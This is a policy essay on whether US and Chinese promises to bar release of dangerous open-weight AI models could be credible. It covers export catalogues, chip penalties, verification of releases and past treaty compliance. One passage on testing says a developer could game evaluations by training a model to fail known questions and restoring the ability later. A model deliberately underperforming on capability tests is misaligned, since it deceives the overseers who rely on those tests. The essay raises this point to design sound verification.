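The draft treats publishing a restricted model more leniently than exporting it to a single customer. A company would have to apply for an ordinary licence to install the model for one foreign customer, but would get a licence automatically to release it to everybody. A ministry spokesperson said that companies could export in such cases practically as soon as they had reported their plans (Phoenix News 凤凰网, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China. A successor of the same size would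 be restricted but would still qualify for automatic approval if Moonshot published it.

The prohibitions might do more. If officials decided that a general-purpose model that is good at writing malware counted as technology for generating malicious code, they could forbid its release. If they applied the phrase only to purpose-built tools, it would not cover most dangerous open models. Technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities is in the milder, restricted category.

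One part of the notice took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including any already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and went on to publish models, according to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reported that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered some models not yet released.

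Registration lowers i, the risk that Beijing wants to keep its promise and fails, because officials hear of some releases in advance. But companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They also have to give details of the recipient and the destination country, a requirement that suits a contract with one customer better than a public upload.

### How the draft could become a release ban

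The commerce ministry could stop releases without a new law. Under the Foreign Trade Law, it draws up and revises the catalogue with other departments, and it has done so several times since 2001. It could move frontier models to the prohibited list or remove the automatic licence for publication. The Export Control Law of 2020 also allows temporary controls of up to two years on items outside the regular control lists.

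These laws cover exports, but an agreement on weights would have to cover all publication. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public inside China. None of these laws or rules clearly forbids a developer from posting weights on a Chinese website for Chinese users, and others could then copy them abroad. Beijing could cover such posts by treating any public upload as an export.

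The catalogue is also better suited to guarding a technological lead than to setting a release threshold. Yuyuan Tantian's examples of the numerical criteria are more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capabilities among the world's top ten. The ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies once they were no longer advanced. But a model that can break into networks remains dangerous even when ten better models exist, so routine updates could allow the release of a model that an agreement with Washington was meant to keep private.

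Between July and October, officials in Beijing also went from discussing limits on open models to proposing to license them almost automatically. Companies had pressed their case in consultations during those months, and lawyers involved told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of their concerns. Beijing had made no promise at that stage, and consulting companies probably improved the rules. But the same companies could ask for the same relief after Washington had come to rely on a ban.

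### Why Beijing might want to let a release go ahead

China has gained much from open models. DeepSeek's success showed that China was not as far behind as many had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Webster suggests that foreign users may come to think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. A popular open model also helps a start-up attract investors and talented staff. Cheap open models undercut American companies that charge high prices for closed ones, which may please Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls.

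On 17 July 2026, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risks.

Webster thinks they misread Xi's speech. Xi set out four views on AI, and openness was part of the first. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and at the end he called for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 national plan, before the rise of large language models. Webster thinks the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

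Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, gave more weight to the dangers. Shortly before the speech, he told Shen (2026) that as open models became nearly as risky as Anthropic's Mythos, China might make "the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. So far the October draft fits Webster's reading better, because it combines bans on some offensive tools with easy licences for open models. Witzke's prediction has barely been tested, since Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks.

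Under either reading, Xi's remarks are a problem for Washington. If Beijing signed an agreement on weights, officials could cite his remarks about control to justify keeping it or his remarks about openness to justify dropping it, so they could change course later without contradicting him.

### Long terms and party institutions

Defenders of Beijing's credibility can reply that its leaders stay in office. Xi has led the party since 2012 and faces no term limit, whereas the White House may change hands every four years. To see how much this helps, split v, the yearly chance that a government drops its promise, into two parts:

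v = t·s + (1 − t)·m.

Here t is the chance that a new leader takes over during the year, s is the chance that the new leader drops the promise, and m is the chance that a leader who stays drops it. Suppose that for Washington t is 0.2, s is 0.5 and m is only 0.02, because a statute makes it hard for a sitting president to back out. Then v is about 0.12. If t is zero for Beijing, v equals m, so Beijing's promise is safer as long as Xi's yearly chance of changing his mind is below 12%. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. But North and Weingast's argument is mainly about m, and long terms in office don't reduce it.

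Xi has changed course abruptly before. In October 2022 he defended his strict Covid policy at the party congress, and by early December the government had abandoned most of it. The value of t will not stay at zero forever either. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so a change of leader could come at a time foreigners cannot plan for.

A second reply is that autocrats can bind themselves through a ruling party. In *Investment without Democracy* (2011), Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer argue that people invest under some rulers who could seize their profits because those rulers let party members organise and find out how other members are treated. If the ruler robs one member, the rest can act together against him. Their example is the Chinese Communist Party after Mao. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), Beatriz Magaloni similarly argues that a dictator's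 allies will plot against him unless they trust his promise to share power, and that they can trust it more if the party controls appointments and promotions.

Both theories have some merit, since China's record of private investment would be hard to explain if its rulers' promises were always worthless. However, they concern promises to insiders. A party member who loses a factory can appeal to colleagues who fear for their own, but none of them would feel threatened if Xi broke a promise to Washington. Insiders with money in AI companies, or officials whose cities host them, might even urge him to allow the release of model weights. As with Stasavage's Whigs, a check helps only those whose interests it represents.

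Personal rule has probably weakened the check as well. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a member of its Politburo and one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces. Colleagues who can lose their posts this way will hesitate to organise against the leader, which probably keeps his audience costs low.

### When restraint serves Beijing anyway

A government needs little to bind it to a promise if it would act the same way without one. China has its own reasons to fear dangerous models. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. The ministry's spokesperson, explaining the October draft, warned that AI tools for malicious code could be used against China's critical infrastructure and defence industry, or obtained by non-state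 groups.

Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats will one day lead Beijing to restrict open models. He is more sceptical of the common idea that the party will do so to keep them from dissidents. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Self-interest is the best reason to believe a Chinese promise, but it applies only to releases that Beijing itself fears. Webster infers from the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. American officials have been more concerned about Chinese open models. An agreement would matter most for models that Washington considers too dangerous to release and Beijing does not. Beijing's own interests favour publishing those models, and no domestic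 institution would prevent it.

### Chips as an outside penalty

Washington might try to make up for the lack of legal limits in Beijing by threatening to withhold chips if China breaks its promise. Chinese developers need American chips much as the Stuart kings needed credit, and lenders who could not sue a king could still refuse him another loan.

Washington can restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips even outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to double,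 to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That would be a heavy penalty, but Washington introduced the rule without any agreement on weights, so Beijing cannot avoid the penalty by honoring an agreement. A penalty deters a breach only to the extent that it leaves a government worse off than keeping its word would. Suppose full access to American chips would be worth 10 a year to Beijing and existing controls have reduced this to 3. Washington can then take away at most 3 more. If it restored access worth 5 on condition that no Chinese developer published a forbidden model, Beijing would have 8 to lose.

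Rented computing would suit such a bargain better than exported chips, because an overseas data centre can cut off a customer within the day, whereas Washington cannot take back a chip once it is in China. Since the November rule works through licences, the Commerce Department could make them conditional on restraint. It could also penalise only the company that had published a forbidden model. Each developer would then have its own reason to obey a ban, which would lower i as well as v.

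For this to work, Beijing would have to believe that good behaviour would keep the computing available. If Washington might cut it off anyway, over Taiwan or trade, Beijing would gain less by holding back. The two governments already disagree over such measures. In October the commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, in a statement published by Beijing Review as *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Congress could also write chip controls into a statute that the president had no power to relax. Legal limits make an American promise of restraint more believable, but in that case they would also prevent Washington from offering the reward.

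Beijing can also retaliate against American penalties. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for information on trade controls, describes five countermeasures to American import restrictions that Beijing announced on 5 August 2026. These included tighter controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States, sanctions on seven American companies, and the first national security investigation under China's Foreign Trade Law. An American president who expected a similar response might not punish a forbidden release, particularly if the model's danger was disputed.

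Chip controls may even encourage companies to publish model weights. Webster points out that Chinese companies with too few chips struggle to serve their users while training new models. Publishing the weights moves some of the work of serving users onto the users' own hardware. Cutting off a developer's computing after a forbidden release would delay its next model, but would also give it another reason to publish that model.

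## What each side can see of the other's law and conduct

Washington could use chips to punish a broken promise only if it knew that Beijing had broken it. Both governments would need to know what the other's rules are and whether it follows them. Legibility is how well outsiders can understand a state's rules, and the process for changing them, from public sources. Observability of compliance is how well the other side can tell whether a government is keeping its promise. A state can have one without the other. If Congress banned the publication of dangerous weights, Beijing could read the whole law and still not know whether an official had quietly licensed an exception. If China's leaders gave the same order in secret, Washington could not read it, but would notice if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

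### Why openness might make a promise believable

In *Reliable Partners* (2003), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that democracies make better treaty partners partly because outsiders can watch their politics. Before a democracy leaves an agreement, its legislators, officials and newspapers usually debate leaving in public, so its partners have time to prepare. This openness also makes cheating harder, because the government has to hide its plans from its own opposition and press.

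Advance warning is less useful when the agreement concerns weights. If Beijing saw Congress preparing to drop a release threshold, it could spend the remaining months repairing vulnerable software. It could also let Chinese developers publish first.

In *Democracy and Transparency* (2011), James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland tested whether democracies are more open by comparing how much policy-relevant data governments reported to the World Bank's World Development Indicators. They treated missing figures as a lack of transparency. Democracies reported more, even after the researchers adjusted for income. Some governments may leave gaps because they have too few statisticians, but the income adjustment should partly account for that. A bigger problem here is that the measure covers mostly economic and social statistics. A government can publish its unemployment rate every month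 and still keep its security policy secret, and Washington has treated its threshold for dangerous AI as security policy.

### The August 2026 testing framework

Some American AI rules are as easy for outsiders to read as Lipson's argument would suggest. The Federal Register published the executive order behind the government's testing scheme in full three days after Trump signed it, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Anyone in Beijing could therefore check that the order set no binding limit on weights.

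The same order keeps the most important details secret. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". That threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). To use the threshold in an agreement on weights, Washington would have to disclose it to Beijing while withholding it from the American public.

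The order did not classify the framework itself, but the White House withheld it. An official told Axios that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

Companies saw the framework on 4 August. It left out open models and stated that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after their release, according to people briefed on the meetings (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*). Chinese open models would not face government testing either, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fung (2026, *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing*). But officials had also told companies that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). By 13 August the White House was preparing to include them once they reached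 frontier-level capabilities, according to a WIRED report cited by PYMNTS (2026, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*).

It is unclear whether the White House ever made that change. It had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Over nine days, a Chinese official following the American press would have read that the framework excluded open models, that it might include them, and that it soon would include them, with no official text to check these reports against.

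Still, much of the openness that Lipson described was present. Reporters learned the main points within about a day. Five Democratic senators had already asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Mitchell reported that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In September, a coalition from both left and right was still asking for publication, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Chinese officials could follow all of this, but they would have learned more from the document's exact definitions than from a public dispute about it.

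Some of the secrecy may be justified. Campus Technology points out that attackers could use detailed hacking tests to improve their own systems. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Under an agreement with China, the two governments could likewise publish the procedure and the pass mark but keep some of the test questions secret.

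Washington's publication of test results has also been in doubt. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI still published a report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and another, with Britain's AISI, on Kimi K3 on 23 July, so any such order did not stop all publication. Both reports assess Chinese models, so Beijing learned little from them about what American officials had found in unreleased American ones.

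### What Beijing publishes and what it keeps back

China publishes more of its AI rules than its reputation for secrecy suggests. Its 2023 rules on generative AI are public, and so is a register of the AI services that have completed the required filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The register listed 302 services at the end of 2024. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published exact pass marks for models. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Outsiders can learn far more from these figures than from Washington's threshold, which is classified.

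However, the Chinese pass marks mainly concern what a model may say, including about politics, and do not measure whether it can break into a network. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks Beijing could easily adapt its existing review to restrict models for safety reasons. The register would also need to change, because it lists services and does not show whether a company plans to publish the weights. An entry shows that a service completed its filing, but the company's security assessment and the officials' reasoning stay private.

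Some Chinese safety research is public too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and described some of its tests in a November 2025 report. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* calls the benchmark the clear standout among three Chinese evaluations for its regular updates, although CAICT's announcement of its 2026 tests gave few details. The Wire China reports that a government-affiliated institute has tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. American negotiators could learn from such reports which tests Chinese experts already accept.

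Outsiders can see less of how policy changes in Beijing than in Washington. China's commerce ministry published its October draft on technology exports, but foreigners know about the earlier meetings between officials and AI companies only from unnamed sources. In Washington, outsiders can read bills and count likely votes, although the confidential letter to Anthropic in June showed that an American rule can also change without notice.

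### Four questions after a suspicious release

If someone published a model that seemed to exceed the agreed threshold, the other government would want to know whether the weights were public, whether the model did exceed the threshold, whether the responsible government had tried to stop the release, and, if that government blamed a leak, whether someone had allowed the leak on purpose.

Anyone can tell almost at once whether a developer has published a model's weights, because a developer that publishes weights wants people to find them. Testing the model takes longer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after Z.ai released the model on 16 June. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers.

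The Wire China argues that open models are unusually suitable for cooperation between rivals, since researchers anywhere can check them without trusting the developer. This is a strong point, but it applies less well to the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which either government can afford but many independent researchers could not.

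Testers and developers may also reach different conclusions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI, using a software test it had not published, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 generally scored higher than Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, while British and American testers found it well behind the most recent leading models at hacking. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measured different skills. But a release threshold would give developers a new reason to dispute results. Developers now like high scores, but one that needed permission to publish a model's weights would prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities.

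Evidence of what a government did, or of whether a leak was deliberate, may never become public. In March 2023 an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing only with approved researchers. Anyone could see that the weights had leaked, but the files did not show who had passed them on or why.

### A disputed release, step by step

Kimi K3 is a good test case. Suppose that by July 2026 the two governments had promised to ban the publication of any model that could complete the 32-step network attack.

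Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. In its tests, the model started with initial access to a simulated network and reached step 17 of an attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

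Washington could now reasonably say that the model completes the attack, so Beijing must stop the upload within four days. Beijing could just as reasonably reply that a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten does not "complete" the attack, and that the negotiators had in mind the best closed models, which succeed in six or seven.

More testers might not settle the argument. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, ten attempts would produce no successes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If an American and a Chinese laboratory each ran ten attempts at that rate, there would be about a 45% chance that one would honestly report at least one success and the other would honestly report none. The true rate is also uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with anything from under 1% to over 40%.

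Suppose Moonshot publishes the weights on 27 July. (It did later publish them, under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.) Everyone knows the same day that the weights are public. Testers can then remove the safeguards, run many more attempts, and run tests they had to skip in July, when Moonshot's hosting setup limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection. After a few weeks the two governments might agree that the model exceeds the threshold, but people around the world would already have copies.

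Beijing might then produce an order dated 25 July that told Moonshot to wait, and say that the company had disobeyed. An official could have backdated the order, so Washington would watch how Beijing treated Moonshot. A heavy fine or a long delay to its next model would suggest that Beijing was sincere, because punishing a leading company would hurt China too. But a lack of punishment would prove little, since Beijing might forgive a company that had disobeyed if it needed the company's next model.

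Beijing might instead say that a thief had leaked the weights. That would be hard to believe if they were uploaded from Moonshot's official account with a user guide and a custom licence. Without these signs, the upload could be either a theft or a deliberate leak disguised as one. The company's access logs would be the best evidence, but Chinese investigators would control them.

If an American developer had published the model, Washington might blame a judge for allowing it. Beijing could then read the government's request, the judge's ruling and the date of each in the public court record. That record would be much better evidence than an order produced afterwards, and it is the clearest example of how legible law makes conduct observable. The court record would not help if Washington had tried to stop the developer through a confidential letter or a phone call.

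### Monitoring and secrecy

Governments could answer more of these questions if they let each other look inside their AI companies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals usually refuse such access. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring may reveal information that makes a state easier to attack. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely accept, they cannot agree. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Iraq, for example, had reason to fear that the United States would use inspectors' findings to attack the regime.

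The problem almost disappears once weights are published, because a foreign tester who examines them learns nothing that others could not. A promise not to publish certain weights therefore needs far less intrusive monitoring than a promise not to train certain models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a US-led and Chinese-led ban on training runs above a limit of, for example, 10²⁴ operations. Enforcing it would require governments to locate AI chips, give inspectors continuing physical access to them, and interview researchers. Washington or Beijing could detect a forbidden open-weight release with little more than an internet connection and a testing laboratory.

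But they would detect it too late. To get a warning while the developer can still keep the weights private, they would have to examine the model before its release, which brings back the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe. A foreign tester could learn the model's strengths, weaknesses and planned launch date. With enough access, the tester could use the model's answers to train a rival. If the model found new ways into computer networks, the tester's government would learn them too. Since the NSA helps run the American process, a Chinese developer would have an obvious reason to refuse.

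Testing another country's models is difficult to arrange even between allies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted an American review of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the institute tested them, "because they’re American companies". If Washington is reluctant to let Britain test first, it is unlikely to invite Chinese testers to examine unreleased American models any time soon.

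Companies sometimes offer a model to users before publishing its weights, which lets foreign testers examine it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, offering it several days before the planned release of the weights. If an agreement required a month of hosted access before every open-weight release, each side could test the other's models without entering a laboratory. The testers would get only the access that customers get, although the developer would have to keep usage limits and account rules from blocking the tests.

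### What the proposed remedies would reveal

| Remedy | Are the weights public? | Is the model above the threshold? | Did the government try to stop it? | Was a leak deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | No help | Much clearer, usually after release | No help | No help |
| Joint evaluation before release | Advance warning | Much clearer, before release | Some evidence | No help |
| Notification | Advance warning | More time to test | Some evidence | Little help |
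| Checks at hosting platforms | Advance warning for some uploads | Clearer for models on those platforms | Little help | Some evidence |

The Wire China proposes a working group of American and Chinese experts that could lead to shared standards for high-risk open models. The group could begin by setting the number of attempts in a test and the pass mark. One possible rule is that a model fails if it completes the network attack in at least 20 of 100 attempts. This rule would be wrong less than 1% of the time for a model with a true success rate of 10% or 30%, but a model with a rate close to 20% could pass or fail by chance. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, one test could use up to 10 billion tokens.

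The group could build on draft practices from NIST, the American standards institute, for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users. The draft is public, so Chinese experts can read it too, and NIST is asking for comments until 22 February 2027. Even with agreed methods, a developer that knew the exact questions could cheat by training its model to fail them and recovering the ability later. The testers should therefore keep some questions secret and try to restore hidden abilities with further training.

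Joint evaluation before release would give the two governments a result while they could still act on it. To protect commercial secrets, testers could work on the developer's computers and take away only a pass or a fail. They would also need to confirm that the developer later published the model they had tested. They could do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files, because changing a file almost certainly changes its hash. But even compressing the weights changes the hash, so developers would have to submit every version they planned to publish.

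Notification requires less trust. Each government would tell the other about a planned open-weight release perhaps 30 days ahead, which is longer than the 22 days between GLM-5.2's release and CAISI's report. It could also report any order to delay the release on the day it issued the order. Beijing could not then produce a backdated order after the upload without explaining why it hadn't reported the order at the time. China's new requirement to register technology exports in advance already gives Beijing some of the information it would need. Washington may have less, and so might not be able to notify Beijing of some releases, because the American framework, as first reported, gives developers of open models no part in early review.

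MacCarthy suggests that the United States require cloud companies and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed safety tests before hosting them. This could reach many users, since Chinese companies' models account for 41% of those downloaded from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site, according to The Wire China. The platform's records might also help show whether a leak came from a company's own account. But a developer could publish on a Chinese platform that did no checks, and a leaker could use file-sharing networks with no central host.

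None of these measures would reliably show whether someone had leaked a model on purpose. Scher and colleagues propose using whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to check restrictions on research, and either might expose a staged theft. But a Chinese engineer who told Washington about one would take an enormous personal risk, and an American who told Beijing might face prosecution.

The two governments could agree that each is responsible for every forbidden release from its territory, whatever the cause. Washington would then not have to prove that Beijing ordered a leak, and both would have a strong reason to make their companies guard unreleased weights. But a government would sometimes be penalized for a theft it had tried to prevent. It would accept that more readily if the penalty were fixed in advance and temporary, such as a few months without access to rented chips.

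## How earlier promises were kept

A government deciding whether to rely on the other's promise about weights would look at how well the other had kept earlier promises. Political scientists who compared democracies with autocracies found that democracies are, at most, modestly better at keeping promises. The recent records of Washington and Beijing are more relevant. Their AI understandings of 2026 are too new and vague to test, but several older promises that required a government to restrain private companies can be tested.

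### Democracies and autocracies as partners

*Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) uses game theory to predict which pairs of states will cooperate. In the model, leaders differ in how well they can commit themselves, how much a failed policy hurts them and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. Two democracies or two autocracies cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. Data on friendly and hostile events between states from 1948 to 1978 fitted this prediction. The United States and China are a mixed pair, so the finding suggests they will cooperate less readily than two similar states would. But Leeds studied how readily states cooperate, so the results don't show which partner in a mixed pair is more likely to break a promise.

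Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies. Voters who liked an alliance in peacetime may not want to fight for it, and a new majority may elect leaders who never supported it. In their data on wars, democracies came to their allies' aid less often than other states.

However, such results depend on what counts as breaking an alliance. An early study found that states honoured their alliances in only about a quarter of wars. In 2000 Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell read the treaties, left out wars that triggered no obligation, and got about three quarters. Leeds applied this stricter approach in 2003 and found that nondemocracies broke alliances more often, as did major powers. The finding about major powers counts equally against the United States and China.

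The democratic advantage may have another cause. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman used a statistical model that treats states as a mixture of two populations and accounts for how states develop. With this model, they found that democracies were no more reliable as allies than other regimes. They also found that alliances formed during conflicts were particularly unreliable, which is a reason to negotiate before an AI crisis.

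Other studies look at what happens when leaders change, the usual worry about American promises. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001, identifying cases in which a new leader drew support from different groups than the previous one. Such changes were associated with leaving alliances before their scheduled end in nondemocracies, but had no effect in democracies.

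*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the comparison to economic sanctions, trade and votes in the UN General Assembly. Democracies were at least as consistent as nondemocracies in every area except trade, where both types tended to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over. The data cover countries with more than half a million people over about a century, according to *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023).

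Mattes gives two reasons why democracies are consistent. First, their leaders need many supporters. Two coalitions that each include more than half the voters must share some of them, while two that each include 5% of the population may share none. Second, legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct a new leader. For example, a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval.

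The trade exception matters here because trade, as Mattes points out, divides a country into clear winners and losers, and a release threshold would do the same to developers of open and closed models. Democracies may therefore lose their usual advantage on this subject. The evidence on trade is mixed, though. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader greatly increased the risk of disputes at the World Trade Organization in autocracies but not in democracies.

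These averages may also make the United States look more reliable than it is today. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds suggested that Brexit and some of Trump's foreign policy changes "may be exceptions". Mattes shared Schultz's worry about polarization, particularly if presidents reverse policies mainly because the other party introduced them. But Mattes also noted that during Trump's first term the United States stayed in NATO and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia.

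The finding about autocracies applies less directly to Xi, because China has not changed leaders since 2012, but it is a reason for caution about his successor. In 2014, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez used data on events between states from 1990 to 2004 and found that single-party autocracies were more cooperative than personalist or military ones. This resembles Weeks's ranking for military threats and has the same implication for Beijing.

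### Why a good record can mislead

All these studies face a selection problem, because governments choose which promises to make. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a school board member who has cut spending on music. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in one that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes in each, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

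Downs and colleagues argued that compliance with treaties is high because most treaties require little of states. They define a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. Those scholars blamed most failures on unclear wording, limited capacity and changed circumstances, which are mostly forms of involuntary defection.

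In one example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating leads to two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%.

As an invented example, if governments sign 80 easy treaties and keep 95% of them, and sign 20 demanding ones and keep half, they keep 86% overall. A government that relied on that figure when signing a demanding treaty would greatly overestimate the chance of compliance. A release threshold could begin as an easy promise for Washington, because the leading US developers already keep their best weights private, and become a demanding one if those developers decided to release them.

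The best-known statistical argument about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that, after adjusting for other differences between states, signatories were up to 27% less likely to impose such restrictions. The article seemed to constrain governments, perhaps because they would damage their reputation with investors if they broke a formal promise.

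von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in place in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the change came before signing. In the last four years before states accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After adjusting for other differences, states about to sign behaved much like those that had already signed. The IMF had encouraged them to remove restrictions first, and then to make the promise.

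Von Stein also tried to account for factors researchers cannot observe, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain governments. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed the statistical method and pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They are right that evidence of screening does not rule out constraint, but such evidence does make a good compliance record weaker evidence of constraint than it looks.

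Screening can still be useful to the other side. If Beijing had already stopped several risky releases before signing, Washington would learn something about Beijing's intentions, whether or not signing changed its behavior. But Beijing's reasons for restraint might later disappear.

### Six promises compared

The six cases below are all prominent, several of them because something went wrong. They are too few and too varied to estimate how often either government breaks its word, but they are more useful for understanding how promises fail.

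| Promise | Private actors to restrain | What happened | Kind of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Hardly any | Washington lifted sanctions in 2016 and restored them in 2018 | Voluntary |
| Washington: Paris Agreement, 2016 | Power companies and other polluters | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 | Voluntary exits, after a court blocked part of the plan |
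| Both: cyber-espionage pledge, 2015 | Hackers working for the state | Intrusions fell, but Washington later accused Beijing of breaking the pledge | Probably voluntary, though Beijing denies any breach |
| Beijing: control of all fentanyl-type drugs, 2019 | Chemical producers and brokers | Direct shipments fell sharply, and trade shifted to ingredients | None clear |
| Beijing: Phase One purchases, 2020 | None, although buyers had to cooperate | China bought 57% of the promised total | Mixed |
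| Both: trade truce, 2025 | Few | Both suspended controls but later added others | None clear |

### The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its nuclear programme, and Washington promised to lift many of its sanctions. Four months earlier, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The State Department described the deal as an unsigned set of political commitments.

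Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and Washington lifted the sanctions in January 2016. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018 Trump withdrew anyway and restored the sanctions, objecting that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles and that important limits would expire. No court or legislature had forced him to, which makes this the clearest voluntary defection of the six. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year before exceeding them.

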